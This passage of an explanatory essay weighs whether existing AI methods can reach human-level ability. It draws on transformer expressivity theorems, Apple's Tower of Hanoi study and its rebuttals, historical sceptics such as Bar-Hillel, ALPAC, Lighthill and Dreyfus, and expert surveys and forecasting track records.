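| Proportional to *n*<sup>2</sup> | At least everything that a simple computer can solve in about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps | Yes |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the class P, the problems that ordinary computers can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of *n* | Yes |

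The proofs of the positive results use a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves and looks back to the last time the machine was there. The text serves as the memory that a fixed stack of layers lacks. This is about as simple as a combination can be, since it is the same network running repeatedly on its own output.

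Both the positive and the negative results have limits. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The construction also uses an idealised form of attention, a slightly altered network and numerical precision that grows slowly with the input, though *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits Li and colleagues with a similar gain at fixed precision. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for so many steps is probably impractical. The negative results concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't rule out a big enough transformer answering at once about any map with 50 streets.

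Writing out intermediate steps does not overcome the limits of every design. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) studies state space models, alternatives to the transformer whose memory stays the same size however much they read. Because a fixed memory can hold only a limited number of different contents, it can't produce the growing variety of answers needed for a task such as adding longer and longer numbers. The paper proves that such a model must eventually fail at these tasks however many steps it writes, because it can't look back at them. A single call to an outside tool doesn't help either. But the limit disappears if the model can read and write an outside memory as often as it needs to. One model trained this way on sums of up to five digits then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Its training examples spelled out the procedure for addition, so the experiment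 tested its memory, not its ability to discover a method. The theorem about the model alone could not have shown which of these three extensions would work.

### A theorem about every way of learning

In 2024 van Rooij, Guest and colleagues made a much broader claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They said they had proved that creating human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning roughly that the computing time needed grows too fast to be practical. They infer in the abstract that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys". The theorem covers any method of learning from data, so combining such methods would not help if the theorem applied to human behaviour.

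*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) describes the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. In the proof, an engineer receives samples of situations paired with what a person did in each, and must find a program, within a given length limit, that picks suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance would. To show that this is intractable, they start from another problem that theorists already regard as intractable. That problem consists of sample questions with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that either some short program predicts every answer or no short program does appreciably better than guessing. The task is to say which. They argue that anyone with an efficient way to learn human behaviour could solve this problem by applying it to the samples and checking whether the resulting program beat guessing.

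Guerzhoy objects that a method can learn human behaviour without working on those samples. The proof lets "behaviour" follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including one scrambled by a cryptographic function. Real behaviour has far more structure. People's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. If we replace the situations with photographs and the behaviour with labels, the same proof would show that nobody can learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a task neural networks have done well since 2012. It would even show that nobody can learn to tell dark images from light ones.

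This objection invalidates the proof, but its conclusion could still be true. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no efficient method can learn every pattern, which theorists had known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is feasible. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn, even for a method whose built-in assumptions suit it. One could argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so some of what they do must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that learning may become easier if the data include what they wrote down.

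Minsky and Papert's theorem covers too few systems to support a general conclusion about neural networks. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem covers such a broad range of tasks that human behaviour may not be one of the hard ones.

### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple looked for limits by experiment, giving language models four kinds of puzzle in a range of sizes. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves with *n* disks, so ten disks take at least 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging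 stacks of blocks. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 made 25 attempts at each size. They could use up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) but no tools, and a simulator checked every move.

On small puzzles, reasoning models did no better than similar models that answered without extended reasoning. They did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi and, for most of them, at three pairs in River Crossing, which takes only 11 moves. Near the point of collapse they also began to reason less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

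Lawsen (2025) blamed the test set-up for the models' failures in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he credits mostly to the AI model Claude Opus. Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for at most 12 or 13 disks, and some models stopped and wrote that the answer was getting too long. Apple also marked models wrong on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, several models solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, though he ran few trials.

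The point about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases. They also dropped towers of more than 12 disks, but the main result held. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. If the model had only been shortening its output, the list of moves would have been correct but unfinished, so output length doesn't explain these failures.

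Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still failed at around eight disks. A combination of two copies taking turns did worse than the model alone, struggling from four disks upwards and often moving back and forth without end. In River Crossing, Gemini solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which is large enough to make the puzzle easy with any number of pairs, but had great difficulty with five pairs and a boat for three.

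The weakness in unaided models was real, then. Shojaee and colleagues defended the ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam where students must integrate by hand, which is fair if the aim is to test unaided reasoning. But they also asked how a model that can't reliably carry out steps could be expected to write complex code or coordinate several tools. Later tests count against this doubt about combinations. *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) let models use a Python interpreter and a scratchpad, and reasoning models then did better than ordinary ones at every level of difficulty. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) likewise attributes the collapse to testing models on text alone. Writing a few lines of code that move any number of disks is much easier than listing a thousand moves without a mistake, as most people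 would also find.

Even without a program to work out the moves, a different arrangement of calls to a model can be enough. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Each call to the model produced a single move, and the software kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong. If each answer is right with probability *p* and there is one rival wrong answer, a lead of *k* votes picks the right one with probability

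1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

If the model makes one mistake in every thousand moves, its chance of completing the whole puzzle without voting is about 10<sup>−456</sup>. If each move must win by three votes, the chance rises to 99.9%, provided that the errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in the prompt and chose how to split up the task, so they showed that a combination can carry out a long plan reliably, not that it can devise one. But the models in Apple's study had also failed when they were given the algorithm, the failure that Shojaee and colleagues found most surprising.

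Newer models have the same weakness at greater lengths. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on step-by-step problems of adjustable depth. Without tools, Sol solved 10 out of 10 problems at depth 15 and Claude solved 6 out of 10, but each solved 3 out of 100 at depth 127. At depth 255, the better of the two solved 1%. With tools, the score was 44 out of 50. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 conference paper, estimates that exact step-by-step work starts to fail at roughly 19 to 31 steps and recommends using tools for such work. So a limit can persist in a component through several generations of models without limiting the systems that contain it.

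### Limits that no combination escapes

Some limits apply to every combination of methods. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If one could, another program could use it to predict its own behavior and then do the opposite. Any combination of programs is also a program, so adding search, tools or more models can't overcome this limit. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that a transformer with no limit on its written steps can simulate any Turing machine, so this is the only kind of limit on what it could compute in principle.

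But nobody has shown that people can do what Turing proved programs cannot. Mathematicians settle particular cases, and so do programs. For example, a program could look for positive whole numbers with *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is more than 2, and stop if it finds any. For more than three centuries nobody knew whether such a program would stop, until Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s showed that it won't.

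Limits on computing time can carry over to combinations too. If every part of a system runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length), and the system uses the parts a polynomial number of times on inputs of polynomial length, then the whole system also runs in polynomial time. Playing chess perfectly on boards of every size provably takes longer than polynomial time, so no such system can do it. The same limit applies to people, and programs still beat every human player on the ordinary board, because winning doesn't require perfect play.

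Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, claim a limit that separates machines from people. They argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because human intelligence belongs to complex systems whose behaviour we cannot model accurately. They also reject a common reply, based on the principle that a universal computer could simulate any physical process, including a brain. If that principle is false, people might be able to do something that no program can. Even so, a machine can match people at a task without simulating them, as AlphaGo did after practising against itself. People also cope with open-ended surroundings without an accurate mathematical model of those surroundings. To establish a limit on AGI, Landgrebe and Smith would need to identify a task that people can do and prove that no program can do it by any method.

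Combining methods also cannot make up for missing information. Suppose a spy encrypts a three-letter message by shifting each letter by a secret random amount, and never uses those amounts again. The result could equally well stand for YES, BUT or any other three letters, so no combination of methods can recover the message without the key, which is the list of shifts. Guerzhoy uses this kind of cipher as an example of human behaviour that a machine could not learn to predict if the key were missing from its data. A person who had only the encrypted letters would do no better. People often know things that an AI system has not been told, such as how a patient looks or what a client said last year. This can seriously handicap the system, but a camera or access to the records may solve the problem without any new method.

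## How have earlier verdicts on the limits of AI methods held up?

Few verdicts on AI have come with a proof. Most came from someone who surveyed the field and judged where its methods were heading. Several are now old enough to check, provided we separate the reviewer's predictions from their descriptions of the systems of the day.

### Machine translation

In 1952 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was, by his own reckoning, probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on machine translation. In 1958 he visited almost all the major American research groups, talked to the British ones and read what Soviet work he could get in English. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) concluded that fully automatic translation as good as a qualified person's was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

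Bar-Hillel gave his argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy who finds the toy box he was looking for. A reader knows that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. A computer has no information about the sizes of these things, and Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let it pick the right meaning. His colleagues suggested supplying the missing information. He called that "utterly chimerical", since people know infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. He accepted that a machine might infer such facts, but wrote that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it draw the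 inferences a person would draw in the same circumstances.

That was true in 1960 and was a good reason to expect no such program soon, but it doesn't justify the word "imaginable". The other half of the argument has held up better. Macklovitch (1995) still took it to demonstrate an "inescapable need" for knowledge from outside the language and for the ability to reason about it. Current language models translate the sentence correctly, which they could hardly do without having learned something about playpens and toy boxes from their training text.

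In *Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1953) said that accurate automatic translation would take a memory of trillions of bits, programs that learned, or some combination of the two. DeepSeek-R1 combines them, with 671 billion learned weights that take up about 5.4 trillion bits at eight bits each. In 1960 he still believed that a machine unable to learn "in a sophisticated sense" would never translate well consistently, which may be right. But in *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962) he called speculation about learning machines for translation premature at best, and predicted that automatic translation would "never approach" the quality of qualified translators. Learning machines were indeed no use for translation in 1962, but he had judged a method that later worked by its state at the time.

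ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) was more careful. The U.S. National Academy of Sciences set up the committee to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, and its report followed about ten years and $20 million of research on machine translation. The committee heard from experts, compared costs and considered a test in which people read Russian physics papers. Readers of raw machine output had a comprehension level 29% lower than readers of human translations, and took 21% longer. Machine translation corrected by people cost the Air Force $36 per thousand Russian words, against $33 for human contractors. The output of a 1954 demonstration read better than that of four systems from the mid-1960s, because the demonstrators had used simple or selected sentences.

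ALPAC found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The committee thought a sudden success very unlikely but said nobody could rule one out. It also quoted the MIT researcher Victor Yngve, who was convinced that automatic translation would come some day. How long the verdict held depends on what counts as useful. The Air Force adopted the program Systran in 1970 for readers who needed only the gist, and a free website using it opened in 1997. Systran grew out of the Georgetown University project that ALPAC had criticised, so the hand-written rules of the 1960s eventually produced something people wanted. The larger change came in the 1990s, when, as Prószéky recounts in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report*, large collections of text made new approaches possible.

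The committee's verdict also reduced the research that could have tested it. Hutchins (1996) reports in *ALPAC* that the verdict ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years and gave the public the message that the field was hopeless. Once research has mostly stopped, further years without success are very weak evidence that the verdict was right. The committee had not wanted all research to stop. Its chairman recommended spending up to $3 million a year on the computational study of language, and warned that small-scale experiments with "miniature models of language" had been seriously deceptive. The warning was sound, and would also have helped someone extrapolating from GPT-2's mathematics scores.

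### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill spent two months reading about AI and consulting researchers for the British body that funded much of their work. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments from four other scientists. Lighthill singled out one general cause for 25 years of disappointment, the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible combinations grows enormously with the number of things to combine. If each position in a chess game offers 35 legal moves, there are 35<sup>10</sup> sequences of ten moves, or nearly three million billion. A computer 35 times as fast can look only one move further ahead in the same time.

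The arithmetic is correct, but it applies in full only to a program that examines every possibility. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, replied in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that AI researchers had recognised the problem from the beginning and usually used "heuristic" to mean a device for reducing it. Alpha-beta pruning, which chess programs already used, stops examining a move once it finds that the opponent has a good enough answer. At best, the program then examines only about the square root of the original number of positions, so looking ten moves ahead requires about 53 million positions, roughly as many as looking five moves ahead did before. AlphaGo's policy network later cut the search much further by learning which moves were worth trying.

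Lighthill was right about the systems he examined. The most impressive was Terry Winograd's program, which conversed about toy blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill thought that the combinatorial explosion would prevent its methods from working in a much wider world, and nobody extended them very far. He also called recognising handwriting "completely out of reach". If he meant that it would remain so for long, he was wrong, because by the late 1990s neural networks were reading several million American cheques a day. He reported, with evident agreement, the view that general systems able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge were unrealistic in the 20th century, and this view proved correct. Unlike Bar-Hillel, he put an end date on his forecast, declining to speculate about anything after 2000.

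McCarthy, who was defending AI, made a worse mistake about chess than Lighthill did. Lighthill had observed that the best programs played like good club players and that masters beat them easily. McCarthy agreed, but argued that better search through moves alone would not bring programs to master level. He expected them to need chess ideas, such as how to use a rook and a passed pawn together. He underestimated search. In 1983 a machine called Belle reached the rank of master in the United States, mainly by searching very fast on purpose-built hardware. McCarthy was also too optimistic about the date, and lost a £250 bet on faster progress by 1978.

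### Two philosophical verdicts

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, reviewed AI research for the RAND Corporation in a 1965 paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and expanded the argument in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He found that work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had in each case succeeded early on simple problems and then stagnated. He thought this happened because AI programs applied explicit rules to explicit facts, whereas people rely on a sense of what matters in a situation. In his view, that sense comes from having a body, needs and a familiar world, and nobody can write it down as rules.

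Dreyfus explained remarkably well why programs built on explicit rules would disappoint. His sharper remarks about performance held up less well. In 1965 he noted that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost to one. His mistake, where he made one, was to extend his argument from explicit rules to digital computers in general. A neural network on a digital computer follows rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but nobody has to write down what matters in a situation. Dreyfus later saw neural networks as a real alternative to the approach he had attacked, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do.

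Erik Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) comes closer to a pure claim that existing methods are insufficient. Larson distinguishes three kinds of inference: deduction, which derives what must follow from premises; induction, which generalises from examples; and abduction, which is guessing at an explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. He argues that older AI was built on deduction and machine learning on induction, that no combination of the two amounts to abduction, and that nobody knows how to program abduction. He concludes that general intelligence requires a fundamental discovery.

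A system trained by induction may still be able to learn to perform abduction, even if deduction and induction don't add up to abduction as forms of argument. "Inductive" describes only how the system acquired its weights, and the limits of that method needn't limit what the system can do with them, just as the limits of one threshold unit don't apply to a network of three. A coding agent that sees a program crash, guesses the cause, checks and tries another guess is doing something that looks very like abduction. A defender of Larson can answer that the agent only imitates explanations in its training data, but testing this would require a task on which imitation and abduction give different results.

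Larson discussed one such task, the Winograd schema. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. Language models were already getting about 90% of the best-known set right in 2019, although critics suspected that they exploited accidental clues in the wording. Larson's larger claim, about general intelligence, is still open after five years.

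### Did known methods overturn these verdicts?

People usually conclude that the sceptics were wrong because somebody eventually did what they had doubted. But that doesn't show whether the methods that existed at the time of the doubts would have been enough.

| Claim | What contradicted it | Ingredients already known | Ingredients that came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program would translate like a qualified person (Bar-Hillel, 1960) | Language models of the 2020s | Simple networks that learn; statistics of text | Practical backpropagation, attention, the transformer |
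| Handwriting was out of reach (Lighthill, 1973) | Cheque-reading networks of the 1990s | Networks with several layers | Practical backpropagation, convolutional networks |
| Master-level chess would take more than better search (McCarthy) | Belle, 1983 | Look-ahead search with pruning | Faster, specialised chips |

Only the chess claim was clearly disproved by methods its author knew about. Disproving the other two took backpropagation, which is a major advance even on Constantin's strict scale. Bar-Hillel would have been justified in saying that the methods of 1960 could not translate well and that he did not know when better ones would arrive.

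This only weakly supports today's sceptics, because the fact that engineers used a new idea doesn't prove that they needed it. For example, people built decent translators without the transformer. Three claims are also far too few to establish a rate of any kind.

### Confident in the other direction

In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work a man can do. In 1972, scientists were still writing to Lighthill that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge.

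These predictions were more or less claims that existing methods would suffice. McCarthy traced some of them to the General Problem Solver, a program that Newell and Simon designed with Cliff Shaw. Its inventors believed that any problem-solving ability would fit into its framework, leaving only the specific knowledge to add. McCarthy remarked that if they had been right about the framework, they might have met their dates. He expected someone's general framework to prove adequate eventually, and asked the inventors of the next ones to express their hopes more guardedly.

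In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work did much to make deep learning possible, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The ten years ended in November 2026, and hospitals still employ radiologists. In May 2025 The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than at the time of the prediction, and that they routinely used AI for tasks such as measuring organs and flagging suspicious images. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

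Hinton's error was partly about AI and partly about radiology. Programs did become very good at reading particular images, such as a chest X-ray with one suspected disease, but radiologists also deal with rare conditions, discuss cases with other doctors, take legal responsibility and perform procedures. Bar-Hillel wrongly assumed that a gap in the methods of his time was permanent, while Hinton extrapolated from a method's fast progress on one task to a job that involves many.

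### Three famous failures

People who warn against dismissing future technology often tell three stories. Yudkowsky uses them in his essay on fire alarms, and so does the philosopher Toby Ord in *The Precipice* (2020):

- In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.
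- In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". Within four years Fermi was in charge of the first one.
- Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. He and his brother flew two years later.

In *Failures in technology forecasting*, Michael Aird agrees that nobody should bet their life on an expert's confident denial, but thinks Ord's stories support this less well than they seem to. Many of his points come from Ord's own footnotes. Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong, so the timing was no coincidence, and Rutherford may even have been hiding what he saw as a possible weapon. When someone asked Fermi what he meant by "remote", he said ten percent, and a well-calibrated person who gives ten events a 10% chance should expect one of them to happen. The evidence for Wright's remark is his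 own 1908 speech, and he may have misremembered the remark, embellished it or only been venting frustration when he made it.

Aird also questions Yudkowsky's wider use of the atomic bomb as a comparison. Most people first heard of the bomb when newspapers reported Hiroshima, but the Manhattan Project was a wartime secret, whereas AI laboratories published a great deal when Aird was writing. A reader replied that the important question is how open the laboratories will be when the crucial advances come. That reply has held up well, given how little the leading companies now disclose about training.

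One commenter argues that if Rutherford's denial prompted the discovery, he could hardly have foreseen it, which makes technology look less predictable. Another says that the word "remote" misleads listeners whether Fermi's estimate was poor or he only expressed it badly. The same commenter adds that even an estimate of 10% shows that Fermi lacked most of the information he needed in 1939. That seems right, but it counts against confidence in general, and Fermi was only 90% sure. A third complains that people can always find some reason not to count a failed prediction as a serious one. This is the best objection, because if we excuse failures that way, we should examine successes just as harshly, and people rarely do.

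Aird's strongest point is that hand-picked failures like these barely help to distinguish an excellent record from a terrible one. Suppose eminent scientists have made a thousand confident denials. An author who wants three or four wrong ones can find them whether 1% were wrong, which leaves ten to choose from, or 99%, which leaves 990.

A commenter answers that even hand-picked cases are informative if they come from a small enough set. If aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are both among the hundred most important technologies, then at least 2% of them surprised almost everyone. The reasoning is sound as long as we choose the hundred without considering which ones were surprises. But a minimum of 2% is compatible with being 95% sure that a given technology is not imminent.

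The three stories also have less to do with existing methods than their use in the AI debate suggests. Szilard's idea needed a nucleus that releases more neutrons than it absorbs, and nobody knew of a suitable one until fission was discovered at the end of 1938, so Rutherford was right about the means available in 1933. Fermi was uncertain about a fact of nature, whether uranium would behave as required. Only Wright, if he said it, gave up on something that people could soon build largely from gliders, petrol engines and propellers. Even so, the brothers still had to work out how to control the machine and measure the lift of wings for themselves.

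### Is there a base rate?

Measuring how often confident predictions fail requires a list drawn up before the outcomes were known. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* lists a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by that year. In 2002, Richard Albright had eight experts grade the list, and they judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. They rated the forecast of widespread business use of computers highly and the forecast of human hibernation poorly.

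Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, works out how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, which is ambiguous. But they also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations even odds, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one mean a probability of 83%, so they must have put everything on the first list above that. If so, they were hugely overconfident. Muehlhauser cautions that many of the forecasts were vague, and that nobody asked other experts about the same hundred items at the time, so we can't tell how hard they were.

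In 2014, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues studied five famous AI predictions in detail, including Dreyfus's critique and the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field. They rated Dreyfus's critique highly and found experts overconfident in general. Because they chose the predictions for their fame, their work is a better guide to how such arguments go wrong than to how often they do. They also assessed the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 1999 book made well over a hundred predictions for 2009. Volunteers judged about 42% of these true or mostly true, compared with Kurzweil's own figure of 86%.

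The programmer Dan Luu scored Kurzweil's predictions as 7% correct. Luu took his futurists from Wikipedia's list so that he couldn't pick the failures himself, and every one whose predictions he could score did badly. Michio Kaku got 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu and Armstrong graded different lists of predictions, but Luu was also much less willing to count a near miss as a success. Kurzweil's scores of 7%, 42% and 86% evidently depend a great deal on the grader. Luu also looked at some people he remembered as good predictors, though he admits that choosing them this way was biased. They tended to know their subject in depth and learn from their mistakes, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. Deep knowledge can't be the whole explanation, since hardly anyone in 1960 knew more about machine translation than Bar-Hillel.

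All these lists consist mainly of predictions that something *will* happen, so low scores on them favour the sceptic, if anything. Someone who had denied all hundred of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts would have been right about 55 times. Kahn and Wiener also named ten radical possibilities that they did not expect by 2000, or perhaps ever, but Albright's panel graded only the hundred. To test claims that existing methods will or won't be enough, we would need a list that also includes the methods each claim covers, and none of these studies has one.

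Even then, a good score might not mean much. The only perfect record in Luu's comparison belongs to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's rash predictions. Someone who predicted every year from 1960 to 2025 that AI would not match people at nearly everything in the following year would have been right all 66 times without knowing anything about AI.

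## What do surveys of AI experts show, and how accurate have experts been?

How accurate famous predictions look depends heavily on who chose them. A survey avoids that problem because many people answer the same question before anyone knows the outcome. People often argue against existing AI methods by citing a survey in a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025).

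In that poll, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Of the 475 participants, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Participants could skip topics. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the same share answered the AGI questions as the reasoning questions, the 76% amounts to about 200 people.

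The question was only about scaling, so someone who expects AGI to come from combining language models with other known methods should also answer "unlikely". Many respondents seem to have held a view like this. Of those who took the reasoning questions, 76.9% thought it very important to integrate learning with reasoning. And 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning programs that manipulate explicit facts and rules, which have existed since the 1950s. These answers make it hard to read the 76% as rejecting combinations of known methods. They don't show that respondents thought known methods were enough, since they may have wanted a new idea as well.

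The report nevertheless interprets the 76% as "suggesting doubts about whether current machine learning paradigms are sufficient". Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* went further, reporting that current approaches were unlikely to match human intelligence. Yet the panel's reasoning chapter lists as an open question "Are further breakthroughs, beyond both LLMs and traditional symbolic reasoning, required", and its embodied AI chapter suggests that researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks they need.

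We also can't turn the 76% into a probability, because the same figure is consistent with different average estimates. If those respondents gave scaling a 5% chance on average and the rest gave it 60%, the average for the whole group would be 18%. If the two figures were 35% and 80%, the average would be 46%.

### How much does the wording matter?

When surveys ask experts directly for dates or probabilities, the answers depend a great deal on the wording. The research group AI Impacts began a series of surveys in 2016 that asks some researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others about occupations. In 2016 the combined answers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within about 45 years and of machines doing every occupation within 122 years. In the 2023 survey, researchers again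 expected machines to master every task long before every occupation.

Perhaps people who think about a whole job remember difficulties that they forget when they think about its individual tasks. A date that moves by 77 years when the question changes slightly doesn't deserve much confidence. Even the people asked about whole jobs gave, on average, a 10% chance within 20 years.

Experts' forecasts have also moved earlier between surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that recontacted some of the 2016 respondents, and reports that researchers now expected many milestones sooner. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2059. The next survey, conducted in October 2023 and published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gave 2047. The date moved twelve years earlier in little more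 than one year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The later survey covered more conferences, but researchers from the added ones gave similar answers, so the change in the sample doesn't explain the shift. A surprising event can justify changing a forecast, but when forecasters repeatedly revise in the same direction, their earlier forecasts were probably biased in the opposite direction.

In 2025 a dispute about wording arose over a much more careful project, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP regularly collects numerical forecasts from several hundred experts and from "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) described three scenarios for 2030 and reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress, in which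 AI matches or surpasses the best people in most domains. But the experts had been asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match.

A reader objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The institute accepted this and changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The figure can still be read as the probability that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid", but experts with very different beliefs about AI could give the same answer. One might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panellist chooses "rapid", while another might be certain that the panel will be divided and 23% will choose it.

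The same reader complained that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious, and took it to be close to AGI. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. A LEAP researcher replied that respondents only had to choose the closest match, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened by 2025.

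### How far have we come?

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Robin Hanson, an economist who used to do AI research, describes asking experts about past progress instead of a date for human-level AI. At an AI conference in 2012, he asked people with twenty years in the field how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. They roughly agreed with his own estimate of 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. He concluded that there was probably at least a century to go.

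A field that covers 10% of the distance in 20 years needs another 180 years at the same speed, and a field that covers 5% needs another 380. Hanson kept asking experts for another five years, and their answers varied a lot. Wendy Hall reported less than 1% for computer-assisted training, and Claire Cardie reported 20% for language. Two people said that programs for solving constraint problems, such as timetabling, had already reached or passed human level twenty years earlier. Hanson asked about each field as people had defined it at the start, because it is easy to redefine a field around whatever has worked since.

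AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* offers a way to test the assumption of constant speed. The 2016 survey had asked a similar question of researchers with different amounts of experience. If a field moves at a constant speed, someone who has watched it for five years and someone who has watched it for 25 should calculate the same time remaining, but the times differed.

| Time in the subfield | Respondents | Median years left, counted from 2020 |
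|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

The simplest explanation is that most of the progress was recent, and 67% of respondents said that their subfield was speeding up. Newcomers may also overrate the progress they have seen, and there were only eight veterans. But acceleration can greatly shorten the time remaining. Suppose a field has covered 10% of the distance in 20 years while its speed doubled every ten years. If this continues, it will cover the other 90% in about 30 years, instead of the 180 it would take at its past average speed. If its speed had doubled every five years and continued to do so, the other 90% would take about 16 years.

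None of the people Hanson asked in 2012 had noticed any acceleration, but all three who commented on speed after January 2015 had. At a constant rate of progress, Cardie's 2013 estimate of 20% implies that language processing would reach human level in 2093 and would cover only another 13% of the distance by 2026. The change from the programs of 2013 to today's language models seems much larger than that.

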